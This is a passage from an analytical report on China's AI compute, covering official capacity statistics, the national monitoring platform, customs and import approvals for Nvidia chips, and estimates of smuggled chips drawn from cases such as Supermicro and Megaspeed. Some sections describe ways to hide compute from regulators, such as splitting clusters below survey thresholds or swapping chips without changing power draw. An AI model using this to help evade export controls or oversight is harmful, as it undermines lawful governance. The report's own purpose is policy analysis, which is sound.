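| End of 2025 | NDA | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| End of March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| End of July 2026 | NDA | 2,450 | 2.48 million |
| End of September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

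*截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) gives the July figure, and *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives the September figure. Official bodies give somewhat different totals. The head of the National Institute of Data Development put the total at 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), which is 215 EFLOPS more than MIIT's total for the same date. The difference is equal to about 217,000 H100s, or nearly seven clusters of 32,000.

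ChinaTalk's central estimate for chips inside China, excluding remote access, is 1.82 million H100e, or 1.36 million without smuggled chips. The NDA's figure of 1.61 million is about halfway between the two, which could mean that the state counts around half of the smuggled chips.

The estimates are much too uncertain for that. ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips alone is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, and the gap between those figures is larger than its central estimate for all smuggled chips. If Huawei and its competitors had made 250,000 H100e more than ChinaTalk estimates, the NDA's total would match without any smuggled chips.

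Operators might also report different speeds for the same chip. Nvidia's specifications also list a doubled speed for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second, which applies only when software can skip some of the arithmetic. If every operator reported doubled speeds, 1,590 EFLOPS would equal only about 800,000 H100s. The CAICT and ChinaTalk figures are also hard to compare because they may not include the same older chips.

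A newer comparison is just as inconclusive. IFP's estimate of 4.6 million H100e for the end of 2026 implies about 3.5 million inside China, or 2.5 million excluding smuggled chips. If MIIT's total grows by the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will reach about 3 million H100e, which is again halfway between the two figures.

Even if the national total includes smuggled chips, officials may not know that they were smuggled. A data centre can truthfully report 500 PFLOPS without saying how it got its chips. The total doesn't list the chip models and serial numbers that someone would need to compare with import records to tell smuggled chips from legal ones.

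### The comparison with the Top500

Some news reports compared MIIT's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by The Star, puts the figure at more than 6,000 times the Chinese computing power on that list. The article warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, though its headline suggests a huge hidden stock of computers.

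The Top500 supercomputer ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results. China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines, and most companies that own AI clusters have no reason to enter theirs. The ranking measures the speed a machine reaches on a set problem using 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for physics simulations but AI developers mostly don't. MIIT instead adds up AI compute across the whole country, apparently at peak 16-bit speeds.

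The article estimates that the 1,882 EFLOPS would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard, which is probably still too high. Dividing by 8 or 16 is reasonable for some chips, but the H20 performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, against 148 trillion at 16 bits. The right divisor for a data centre full of H20s would be nearly 150.

### The national monitoring platform

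Surveys go out of date quickly, and the government wants to monitor compute more continuously. The NDA's monitoring and scheduling platform began trial operation in 2025. By the end of that year, 高 reported, it could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS, which is 54 percent of the NDA's national total. It covered 1,129 computing facilities, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

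By the end of July 2026 the platform covered 1.45 million of 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 59 percent. The capacity outside it also grew, from 733,000 to 1 million PFLOPS, because new data centres opened faster than the platform expanded. That is equivalent to about 1 million H100s, enough for roughly 30 clusters of 32,000.

MIIT nevertheless announced in September 2026 that China had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of computing power nationwide. It may have meant that its own platform now reaches every region, which would be compatible with the NDA's 59 percent figure. MIIT very probably did not mean that every large cluster reports to one place.

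Officials built these platforms mainly to find customers for spare capacity. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) describes a Beijing healthcare company that ran an AI job on computers in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan instead of spending more than 2 million yuan on its own servers. Such a platform needs data on what sort of computing is available, where it is and how much is free. Public descriptions of the NDA's platform give its coverage in PFLOPS and facilities, but they don't specify whether it also records chip models, users and jobs, which officials would need to know to cap training.

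Officials also can't necessarily direct the work of a data centre they can monitor. According to the NDA's report for 2025, the agency's platform could schedule only about 110,000 PFLOPS, or 7 percent of the national total. To stop a job on the rest, officials would have to contact the operator.

Participation in the official computing platforms looks partly voluntary. Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator (2026) asked computing suppliers to apply to join the city's platforms and to promise to report the type and amount of their computing. MIIT's action plan for connecting computing resources (2025) would assign standard identifiers to "public" computing, connect the leading companies' public resources by 2026 and largely cover the country by 2028. "Public" here seems to mean capacity that outside customers can use. If so, a company could train a model on its own private cluster without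 appearing on the network. A central node issues the identifiers, according to Shanghai's notice on the new computing nodes (2026), but they identify resources offered on the market, which is much less precise than a serial number for each chip.

The state knows more about the largest sites. The NDA counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators at the end of 2025, and TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports 52 facilities with more than 10,000 by June 2026. CAICT considers clusters this large necessary to train large general-purpose models. If officials know where those 52 facilities are, they could send inspectors to all of them within weeks. The threshold is a crude measure of computing power, since 10,000 H20s equal only about 1,500 H100e, but a list of 52 sites is probably more useful for limiting frontier training than a precise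 national total.

### Idle centres, replaced chips and small sites

Local governments built many AI centres before they had customers for them. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. CAICT's 2025 report makes the weaker claim that use varies widely, and says that centres led by local governments and state-owned investors in particular need to improve. It also gives examples of busy centres, including one in Ningbo that reported more than 80 percent use.

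The official measure of occupancy can conceal idle servers, because it counts a server in a rack even if nobody has used it for months. Under the 2024 action plan, data centres were supposed to fill at least 60 percent of their rack space by the end of 2025. A city below 50 percent may lose the chance to build another large centre, so its officials have a reason to report more equipment than it has. Inflated reports would make a cap on compute harder to design, because officials could base it on chips that don't exist.

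Local totals can also include unfinished centres. CAICT's report gives more than 62 EFLOPS for Shenzhen, including capacity under construction, but its figures for Beijing and Shanghai have no such label. Adding up city announcements would therefore mix existing chips with future ones. The census covered existing, unfinished and planned centres, so officials should be able to separate them if the returns are accurate.

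Owners can replace a data centre's chips after it has been approved. Suppose a centre opens with 7,000 H20s, which use 400 watts each, and the owner later replaces them with 4,000 H100s, which use 700 watts each. The chips still draw 2.8 megawatts in total, so the electricity meter shows nothing unusual, but peak 16-bit computing performance rises from about 1,040 to 3,960 PFLOPS. Even an honest owner might not report the change until the next annual survey. A new delivery of servers need not look suspicious either, because the action plan encourages owners of small, inefficient centres to replace old equipment with better machines.

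Small sites can stay out of the records altogether. A developer could divide 32,000 H100s among 128 sites of 250 chips, each just small enough to be left out of MIIT's survey and below the threshold for a separate energy report. If it used 32 sites of 1,000 chips instead, each would exceed both thresholds. The 2025 census notice states no minimum size, but it went to telecoms, cloud and computing companies, so a factory with a few servers in a spare hall might never have received it.

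Training a large model across 128 small sites would be hard, but Chinese telecoms companies have shown that training across a few large ones works. China Unicom linked sites 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95 percent of the computing performance of a single cluster, according to CAICT's 2025 report. China Mobile trained a model with 70 billion parameters across data centres and kept more than 98 percent of single-cluster performance. Both companies are state-owned and used very fast fibre connections. A private developer would probably have to lease similar links from a state-owned carrier, which would have a record of the buildings the links connected.

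## Customs checks and import approvals for Nvidia chips

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, so every H200 that legally enters mainland China has to go through customs, where someone must declare the contents of the shipment in writing. This gives the government a record of the goods themselves, in addition to planning and energy records, which describe buildings. Since 2025 Beijing has also been deciding which Nvidia chips companies may import, and companies have had to tell ministries how many they want and why.

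### What an import declaration records

The importer or its customs agent files the declaration electronically. The standard form has fields for the importer, the company that will use the goods, the foreign seller, the country of origin, the quantity, the price and a ten-digit tariff code. Another field covers the product's name and specifications, which for electronics normally include the brand and model, but the form has no field for serial numbers.

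Tariff codes are too broad to pick out AI chips. A processor shipped on its own usually falls under the international code 8542.31, which covers processors and controllers of all kinds. But many accelerators are shipped inside servers, and customs classifies a complete server as a single item, usually under 8471.50, the code for computer processing units. A server containing eight H200s therefore has the same code as an ordinary web server, with no separate entry for the chips. Even the declared server model may not identify the chips, because manufacturers sell the same model with H100s, H200s or H20s.

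Price is a better way to identify AI servers. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s and more than 20 million yuan for one with Blackwell chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Import prices would be lower, but still many times the price of an ordinary server. An official who searched imports under the customs code for servers for unit prices above 1 million yuan would probably find most of the AI servers that importers had declared honestly. A cluster of 32,000 chips would appear as 4,000 eight-chip servers.

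Customs officers can find false declarations by opening the crates, counting the servers and comparing the labels with the paperwork. They can also copy the serial numbers. But they inspect only some shipments, and the importer may resell the servers a week later. Chinese law also lets customs audit an importer's accounts and goods for three years after releasing a shipment. The state could therefore trace many legally imported chips at least as far as their first buyer, even without a register.

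### The port checks of autumn 2025

For a long time, customs officers rarely questioned the source or end use of imported chips as long as the importer had paid the duties, according to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language news in English.

That changed because of the H20. The US government agreed in the summer of 2025 to let Nvidia resume sales of the chip, and in August Reuters reported that Chinese officials had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to explain why they were buying it. Chinascope reported that in mid-September the internet regulator, the CAC, told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering and testing the chips Nvidia made specially for China, among them the H20 and a graphics card called the RTX Pro 6000D.

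Customs officers then began strict checks on chip shipments at major ports, at first to make sure that companies had stopped ordering those products, according to FT中文网's *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Both products complied with US export controls. Customs later extended the checks to all advanced chips that breached those controls, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports*.

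Customs officials learned the importer, chip model and quantity for each shipment they opened. The checks also showed that Beijing could have customs target particular chip models within a few weeks of the CAC's order.

### The January 2026 halt and the first approvals

In January 2026, Chinese customs authorities also told customs agents that the H200 could not enter China. Chinese companies had by then ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Beijing could stop them at the border without knowing anything about the chips already in the country.

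By 28 January, according to unnamed sources, the government had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and other companies were waiting for permission. Officials therefore knew who wanted the chips and how many. It was unclear what criteria the government was using. Most of what outsiders know about these approvals also comes from unnamed sources.

Reports differ on whether the approvals had a condition attached. TRT World said officials had discussed a quota for Chinese chips, while MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) said buyers were required to keep a fixed 70:30 ratio of Nvidia to Chinese chips. If the ratio applied to the number of chips, the three companies would have had to buy about 171,000 Chinese chips to match 400,000 H200s. If it applied to spending, the number could be very different.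 In both cases, officials would have needed records of the companies' Chinese chip purchases as well as their imports.

The approvals did not lead to prompt deliveries. Wang and Delach noted that the buyers had not yet placed purchase orders for the approved chips. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the number of H200s shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial", as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Counting approved chips as delivered would have overstated deliveries by nearly 400,000, which is not far below ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's legal imports.

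### Rationing by purpose in July 2026

That month Beijing was preparing a smaller allocation. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), citing The Information, put the total at fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested early in the year. Buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, could use the chips only for training and only on public data, which excluded their customers' personal information.

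By the middle of 2026, Washington's limit on legal H200 imports was much looser than Beijing's. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or roughly 750,000 in total, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026). The Financial Times later put the allowance at up to 100,000 per company.

The planning commission, the NDRC, had to approve each H200 purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Its files should therefore show which companies asked for chips, how many they wanted and how many the NDRC approved. From July, the files may also show what the companies promised to do with the chips.

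### The RTX PRO 5500

In September 2026 officials started asking companies about a different chip before they had ordered it. Liu reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Beijing might let some companies buy the RTX PRO 5500, a new Nvidia card for high-end professional computers. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), the industry ministry, MIIT, had asked companies how many they planned to buy and what for, and had told some that it intended to approve the purchases.

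Three weeks later, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million of the cards. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, although Nvidia had indicated that it could make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027. One person said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, which would be about 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies.

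These figures are a poor guide to how much computing the companies need. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a good reason to order too much, and may give the ministry the same inflated figure. The orders also don't show how much computing is available in China in 2026, because Nvidia planned to send only samples in December and start commercial deliveries in early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*).

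### Which H200s arrived

The first substantial deliveries of H200s reached the mainland in the summer of 2026. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. AsiaOne reported that several big internet companies had about 10,000 each by early November. If "several" means three to six, the total was 30,000 to 60,000 chips, enough for one or two clusters of 32,000. A company with only 10,000 would need about 290 days for a training run of 10^26 operations.

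Far more H200s reached Hong Kong but not the mainland. Regulators had told companies that they could ship chips there, because the city is outside the mainland's customs border. AsiaOne reported in November that about 600,000 were in storage there awaiting shipment to the mainland, enough for nearly 19 clusters of 32,000 chips. Running them all would take about 960 megawatts, including cooling, and Tom's Hardware doubts that Hong Kong could supply enough power even for the chips that companies had licences to buy. As long as the chips stay in storage, Beijing can prevent their use without metering anything. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had still reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

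Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check. Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, which is more than the reported deliveries to the mainland but far less than the stockpile in Hong Kong. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the stockpile, and that some of the chips it had sold were also in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, mostly made for Chinese customers.

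Kress also said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. The number of legally imported H200s on the mainland therefore probably remains in the tens of thousands. Chinese customs should be able to produce a much better figure by adding up the import declarations and checking the total against the NDRC's approvals.

| Step | What officials could learn | What they would still not know |
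|---|---|---|
| Port checks, autumn 2025 | Importer, model and number in the shipments they inspected | What was in other shipments, and who bought the chips later |
| H200 approvals, January 2026 | Buyers and numbers, perhaps also their purchases of Chinese chips | Whether and when the chips would arrive |
| H200 rationing, July 2026 | Buyers, numbers and promised use | Where the chips would run, and what they would do |
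| RTX PRO 5500 request, September 2026 | Planned number and purpose | How many cards Nvidia would deliver, and where they would go |

A declaration may include a delivery address, but a company can move its chips to another data centre after customs has released them. Declaring a purpose also does little to limit how the chips are used unless officials check later.

### Checking a "training only" rule

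The reported terms of the July plan include no method of checking how companies use their H200s. Officials could start by visiting the data centers. To train one model on 10,000 H200s, a company would normally connect all 1,250 eight-chip servers to one fast network, which inference doesn't need. Officials could tell from the layout whether a cluster was suited to such training, but not whether the company was using it that way, because a cluster built for training can also serve users.

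The company's job logs would be more useful, because a training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while the load from a chatbot rises in the daytime and falls at night. Officials could compare the logs with detailed power readings, which would show the regular dips of an ordinary training run. They could also order the company to disconnect the cluster from its apps and customer databases. That would make it hard to serve users from the H200s and help enforce the rule about public data. But engineers would still have to copy training data in, and that data could include customer records.

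Even with perfect readings, officials would have to decide what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of modern training, a model writes many answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is technically inference, and it can take up most of the computing. A rule that didn't count this step as training would forbid a normal part of developing a model, while one that did would let a company pass off a good deal of other inference as training.

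A company could also follow the rule exactly and still defeat its purpose. Suppose it moves its model training from 10,000 H800s to 10,000 new H200s, then uses the H800s for inference. It is using every H200 for training, as promised, but the H800s are now doing work that Beijing wanted it to give to Chinese chips. Officials could detect this only if they monitored all of the company's chips.

### Industrial policy or a system for overseeing compute

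Most outside analysts see these measures as industrial policy. Trivium China thinks the July plan gives companies just enough chips to keep training while leaving the inference market to Chinese chipmakers. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing is buying time for a fuller move to Chinese chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who think the government wants to ease the shortage of training compute temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The Chinese commentary that Wang and Delach collected includes fears that imports would take customers from domestic chipmakers, and that CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, would make it expensive for companies to switch to Chinese chips later.

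The choice of chips supports this reading. The port checks began with the H20, which by January 2026 had rivals from Huawei and other Chinese companies. A government mainly worried about large training runs would more likely have begun with smuggled H100s and Blackwells. Beijing did let in the far more powerful H200 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest. The RTX PRO 5500 fits this reading less well, because companies want it mainly for inference. Perhaps the shortage of computing power had become bad enough for officials to compromise.

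The other possibility is that Beijing is building a system for overseeing compute. The NDRC now has a procedure for judging each purchase, MIIT has asked companies for the number of chips and what they are for, and customs has experience stopping specific chip models. Together, these agencies could limit how many advanced imported chips each company receives. This would be fairly easy for the H200, since only about ten Chinese companies have American licences to buy it.

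The reported measures deal almost entirely with purchases. That is enough to protect Chinese chipmakers, but officials who wanted to oversee training would also need to know where the chips went and how they were used. Beijing therefore seems to be motivated more by industrial policy than by a wish to oversee training, although security concerns are apparently behind the rule on public data. The ability to ration chips looks like a by-product, but Beijing could still use it later to cap AI compute.

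Such a cap would apply only to new chips that companies ask permission to import. The 30,000 to 60,000 H200s that reached the big internet companies are about 2 to 3 percent of the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated were already in China. Holding back legal imports also led buyers to turn to intermediaries, and the price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026.

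## Smuggled chips and the resale market inside China

Smugglers don't seek Beijing's approval to import chips, but moving the chips across the border, selling them and connecting them to a power supply can each leave a record in China.

### From a foreign buyer to a Chinese data centre

In the largest cases, a company outside China buys servers and claims it will use them itself. It then sends them to China, where brokers sell them to companies, universities and other users. The false paperwork is mainly meant to deceive the manufacturer and the US government. Reselling the chips inside China isn't illegal, so a Chinese broker has less reason to hide the trade from Chinese officials.

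China's first record of a smuggled chip may be an import declaration. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Some of the gap may have a legal explanation, because China records imports by country of origin, while Malaysia might record a server that travels through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong. But if Epoch AI is right, importers declared the servers to Chinese customs and hid them only from the exporting side. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips.

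A sale inside China normally produces a contract, a bank payment and a value-added tax invoice, which the seller issues through the tax authority's system. The invoice names both parties and has fields for the product, model, quantity and price. Business buyers want an invoice because it lets them deduct the tax. On an H200 server priced at 6 million yuan, the 13 percent tax is about 690,000 yuan if the price includes it. But a seller can write only "server" on the invoice, or offer a lower price for a sale without an invoice.

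Public bodies usually also publish a tender or contract award. Once the buyer switches the chips on, the grid company's meter records the extra load but not its cause.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and massive quantities went on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025, but give no firm figure for the whole period. At the conversion rate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), $510 million of servers is about 29,000 H100e, almost enough for the 32,000-chip cluster.

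The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers before a company audit, then reused some of them for a US government inspection. Chinese officials checking a register could be fooled in the same way if they only counted servers and read their labels, so they would need to see the machines running.

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, who is awaiting trial, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals". Sun's plea is strong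 evidence that there was a smuggling scheme, but it doesn't establish how many of the servers reached China.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, is weaker. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't check.

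Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff, as Stanciuc reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). If both accounts are correct, Megaspeed must have had other suppliers.

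Huang also told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Two days earlier, in closed testimony to the House, he had admitted that some chips ended up in China but said Nvidia didn't know (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He attributed the leakage to Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". If that is true, even a manufacturer that can inspect its customers' sites loses track of its chips after a few sales.

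Huang said he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Five days after the hearing, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao, who is a fugitive, allegedly paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that its business was legitimate and lawful.

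Parts of the Chinese state may have known about these shipments. The indictment describes Shao's electronics company as affiliated with the Chinese military, and the chief prosecutor said some of Megaspeed's customers also had military ties. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), the New York Times cited American intelligence sources in reporting that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. China denies a related allegation about one former executive. Even if all of this is true, a spy agency or military buyer might not tell the NDRC or MIIT how many chips had arrived.

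### Estimating the total from known cases

Epoch AI made two estimates of how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The first starts from a database of chips that are missing or that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted. It contains about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90 percent. The other ten cases range from six chips, handled by a college student, to about 10,000.

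Epoch AI first reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes reports are about 80 percent accurate overall, with a range from 61 to 94 percent. It also assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers went to China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did.

It then increases the result to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes, as its central figure, that prosecutors and journalists have found 25 percent of diverted computing power. That figure draws on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. The range is 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60 percent. Epoch AI expects smugglers' past shipments to be easier to detect than some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier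 deals.

A simplified calculation shows how much the total depends on this assumption. With the midpoints for Supermicro and Megaspeed, about 191,000 of the 282,000 H100e remain. Multiplying by 80 percent for accuracy leaves 153,000, and dividing that by the detection rate gives the total.

| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undetected (H100e) | Undetected, in clusters of 32,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
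| 10 percent | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 | 43 |
| 25 percent | 612,000 | 459,000 | 14 |
| 80 percent | 191,000 | 38,000 | 1 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, which is close to the range in the table. So the uncertainty comes mostly from a detection rate taken from other crimes. That rate also covers only detection by American prosecutors and journalists, so Chinese officials could know about many more of the chips, or fewer.

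The December indictment also raises the possibility that the database counts some chips twice, because Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case as separate. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were part of the $2.5 billion worth of servers, removing the duplicates would lower the middle total in the table from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e. A complete overlap seems unlikely, because Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia and another server company, Aivres, and Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025, before the $510 million worth of shipments.

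### Estimating the total from resellers

Epoch AI's second estimate is based on the Chinese market and builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among the listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for separate cards about 400. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that the data is patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may have advertised the same chips, or chips they had not yet found.

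Like CNAS, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each normally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for higher sales from April to July 2025, when the US had halted H20 exports. The Financial Times reported that resellers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in that period, and that one company sold almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI then adds chips that users obtain without a broker, assuming brokers handle about 82 percent of the total. Its estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

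Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the estimate based on diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the higher estimate, even though it gets less weight, because both distributions include some very large values that pull the averages up.

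Averaging also makes the range narrower than either original range, which would be reasonable if the two methods' errors were independent. But both methods rely on press investigations, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch AI's range.

### Why the three estimates differ

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) | 90 percent range |
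|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not covered | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's yearly figures are medians from a simulation, so they don't add up exactly to its total. CNAS and ChinaTalk start from the same number of smuggled chips in 2024, but CNAS assumes about a third were A100s, which are much slower than the H100s ChinaTalk assumes.

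Most of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 280,000 chips that year and calculates that ChinaTalk's figure corresponds to 216,000. It also assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than in ChinaTalk's estimate. The higher chip count accounts for a little over half of the 168,000 H100e difference for 2025, and the larger share of Blackwells, which are faster, accounts for the rest.

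The three estimates agree, but they are less independent than they seem because Epoch AI also takes its range for the number of sellers in 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the market, the error would affect all three.

### Restricted chips in public contracts

Some restricted chips appear in Chinese state purchasing records. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its paper *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, so an official looking for them would have to read the itemised lists as well as the contract titles.

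One of the buyers was CAICT, the institute under MIIT that calculates official compute totals. It ordered four A100s for a communications management platform. The supplier was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology company, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. The chips were not necessarily smuggled, because the supplier may have had stock from before the October 2022 controls.

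H100s are better evidence, since the US restricted them before Nvidia could sell many in China. They appear in a larger collection of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records that Costello (2026) analysed for the data company WireScreen. The records cover a network of 374 companies and also name A100s, A800s and H800s. Buyers often published notices naming Nvidia products through official military procurement channels. C4ADS had already identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips in 2024, when it reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for the New York Times.

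From these purchases, officials can learn the buyer, the supplier and often the chip model and number. But the 56 chips are only about 0.01 percent of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in. Private companies, which probably buy most of the smuggled chips, don't have to publish tenders. C4ADS (2026) also searched trade data and found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, together worth only $13.4 million. It considers its figures almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly.

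### Large clusters, small resellers and warehouses

A large cluster of smuggled chips is hard to hide from the Chinese government. The owner needs a building and a grid connection, and if the 2025 census covered the site, the owner had to report the number of chips. Officials who doubted the reported number could visit. They could cap the cluster's computing without knowing how the owner got the chips. To prove smuggling, they would probably need to compare serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records, which they presumably don't have.

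Small resellers are also easy to find, since they advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, according to Epoch AI. Chinese officials could learn much more than reporters, because the country's e-commerce law requires marketplaces to verify sellers' identities and keep transaction records for at least three years. Sellers may agree the final deal in private messages, but officials could demand their invoices and bank records.

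Customers are harder to trace than sellers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. MIIT's annual survey leaves out data centres below roughly that size, so many of these buyers may be missing from it, even though their suppliers have their names. Officials could probably collect customer lists from a hundred sellers within weeks, but tracing chips that the first customers had resold would take longer.

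Some users avoid brokers and import chips through a shell company. If Epoch AI's central assumptions are right, this route accounts for about 18 percent of smuggled compute, or 120,000 H100e. These chips are not advertised and may never be sold inside China, so officials would have to rely on customs declarations and the users' own accounts to find them.

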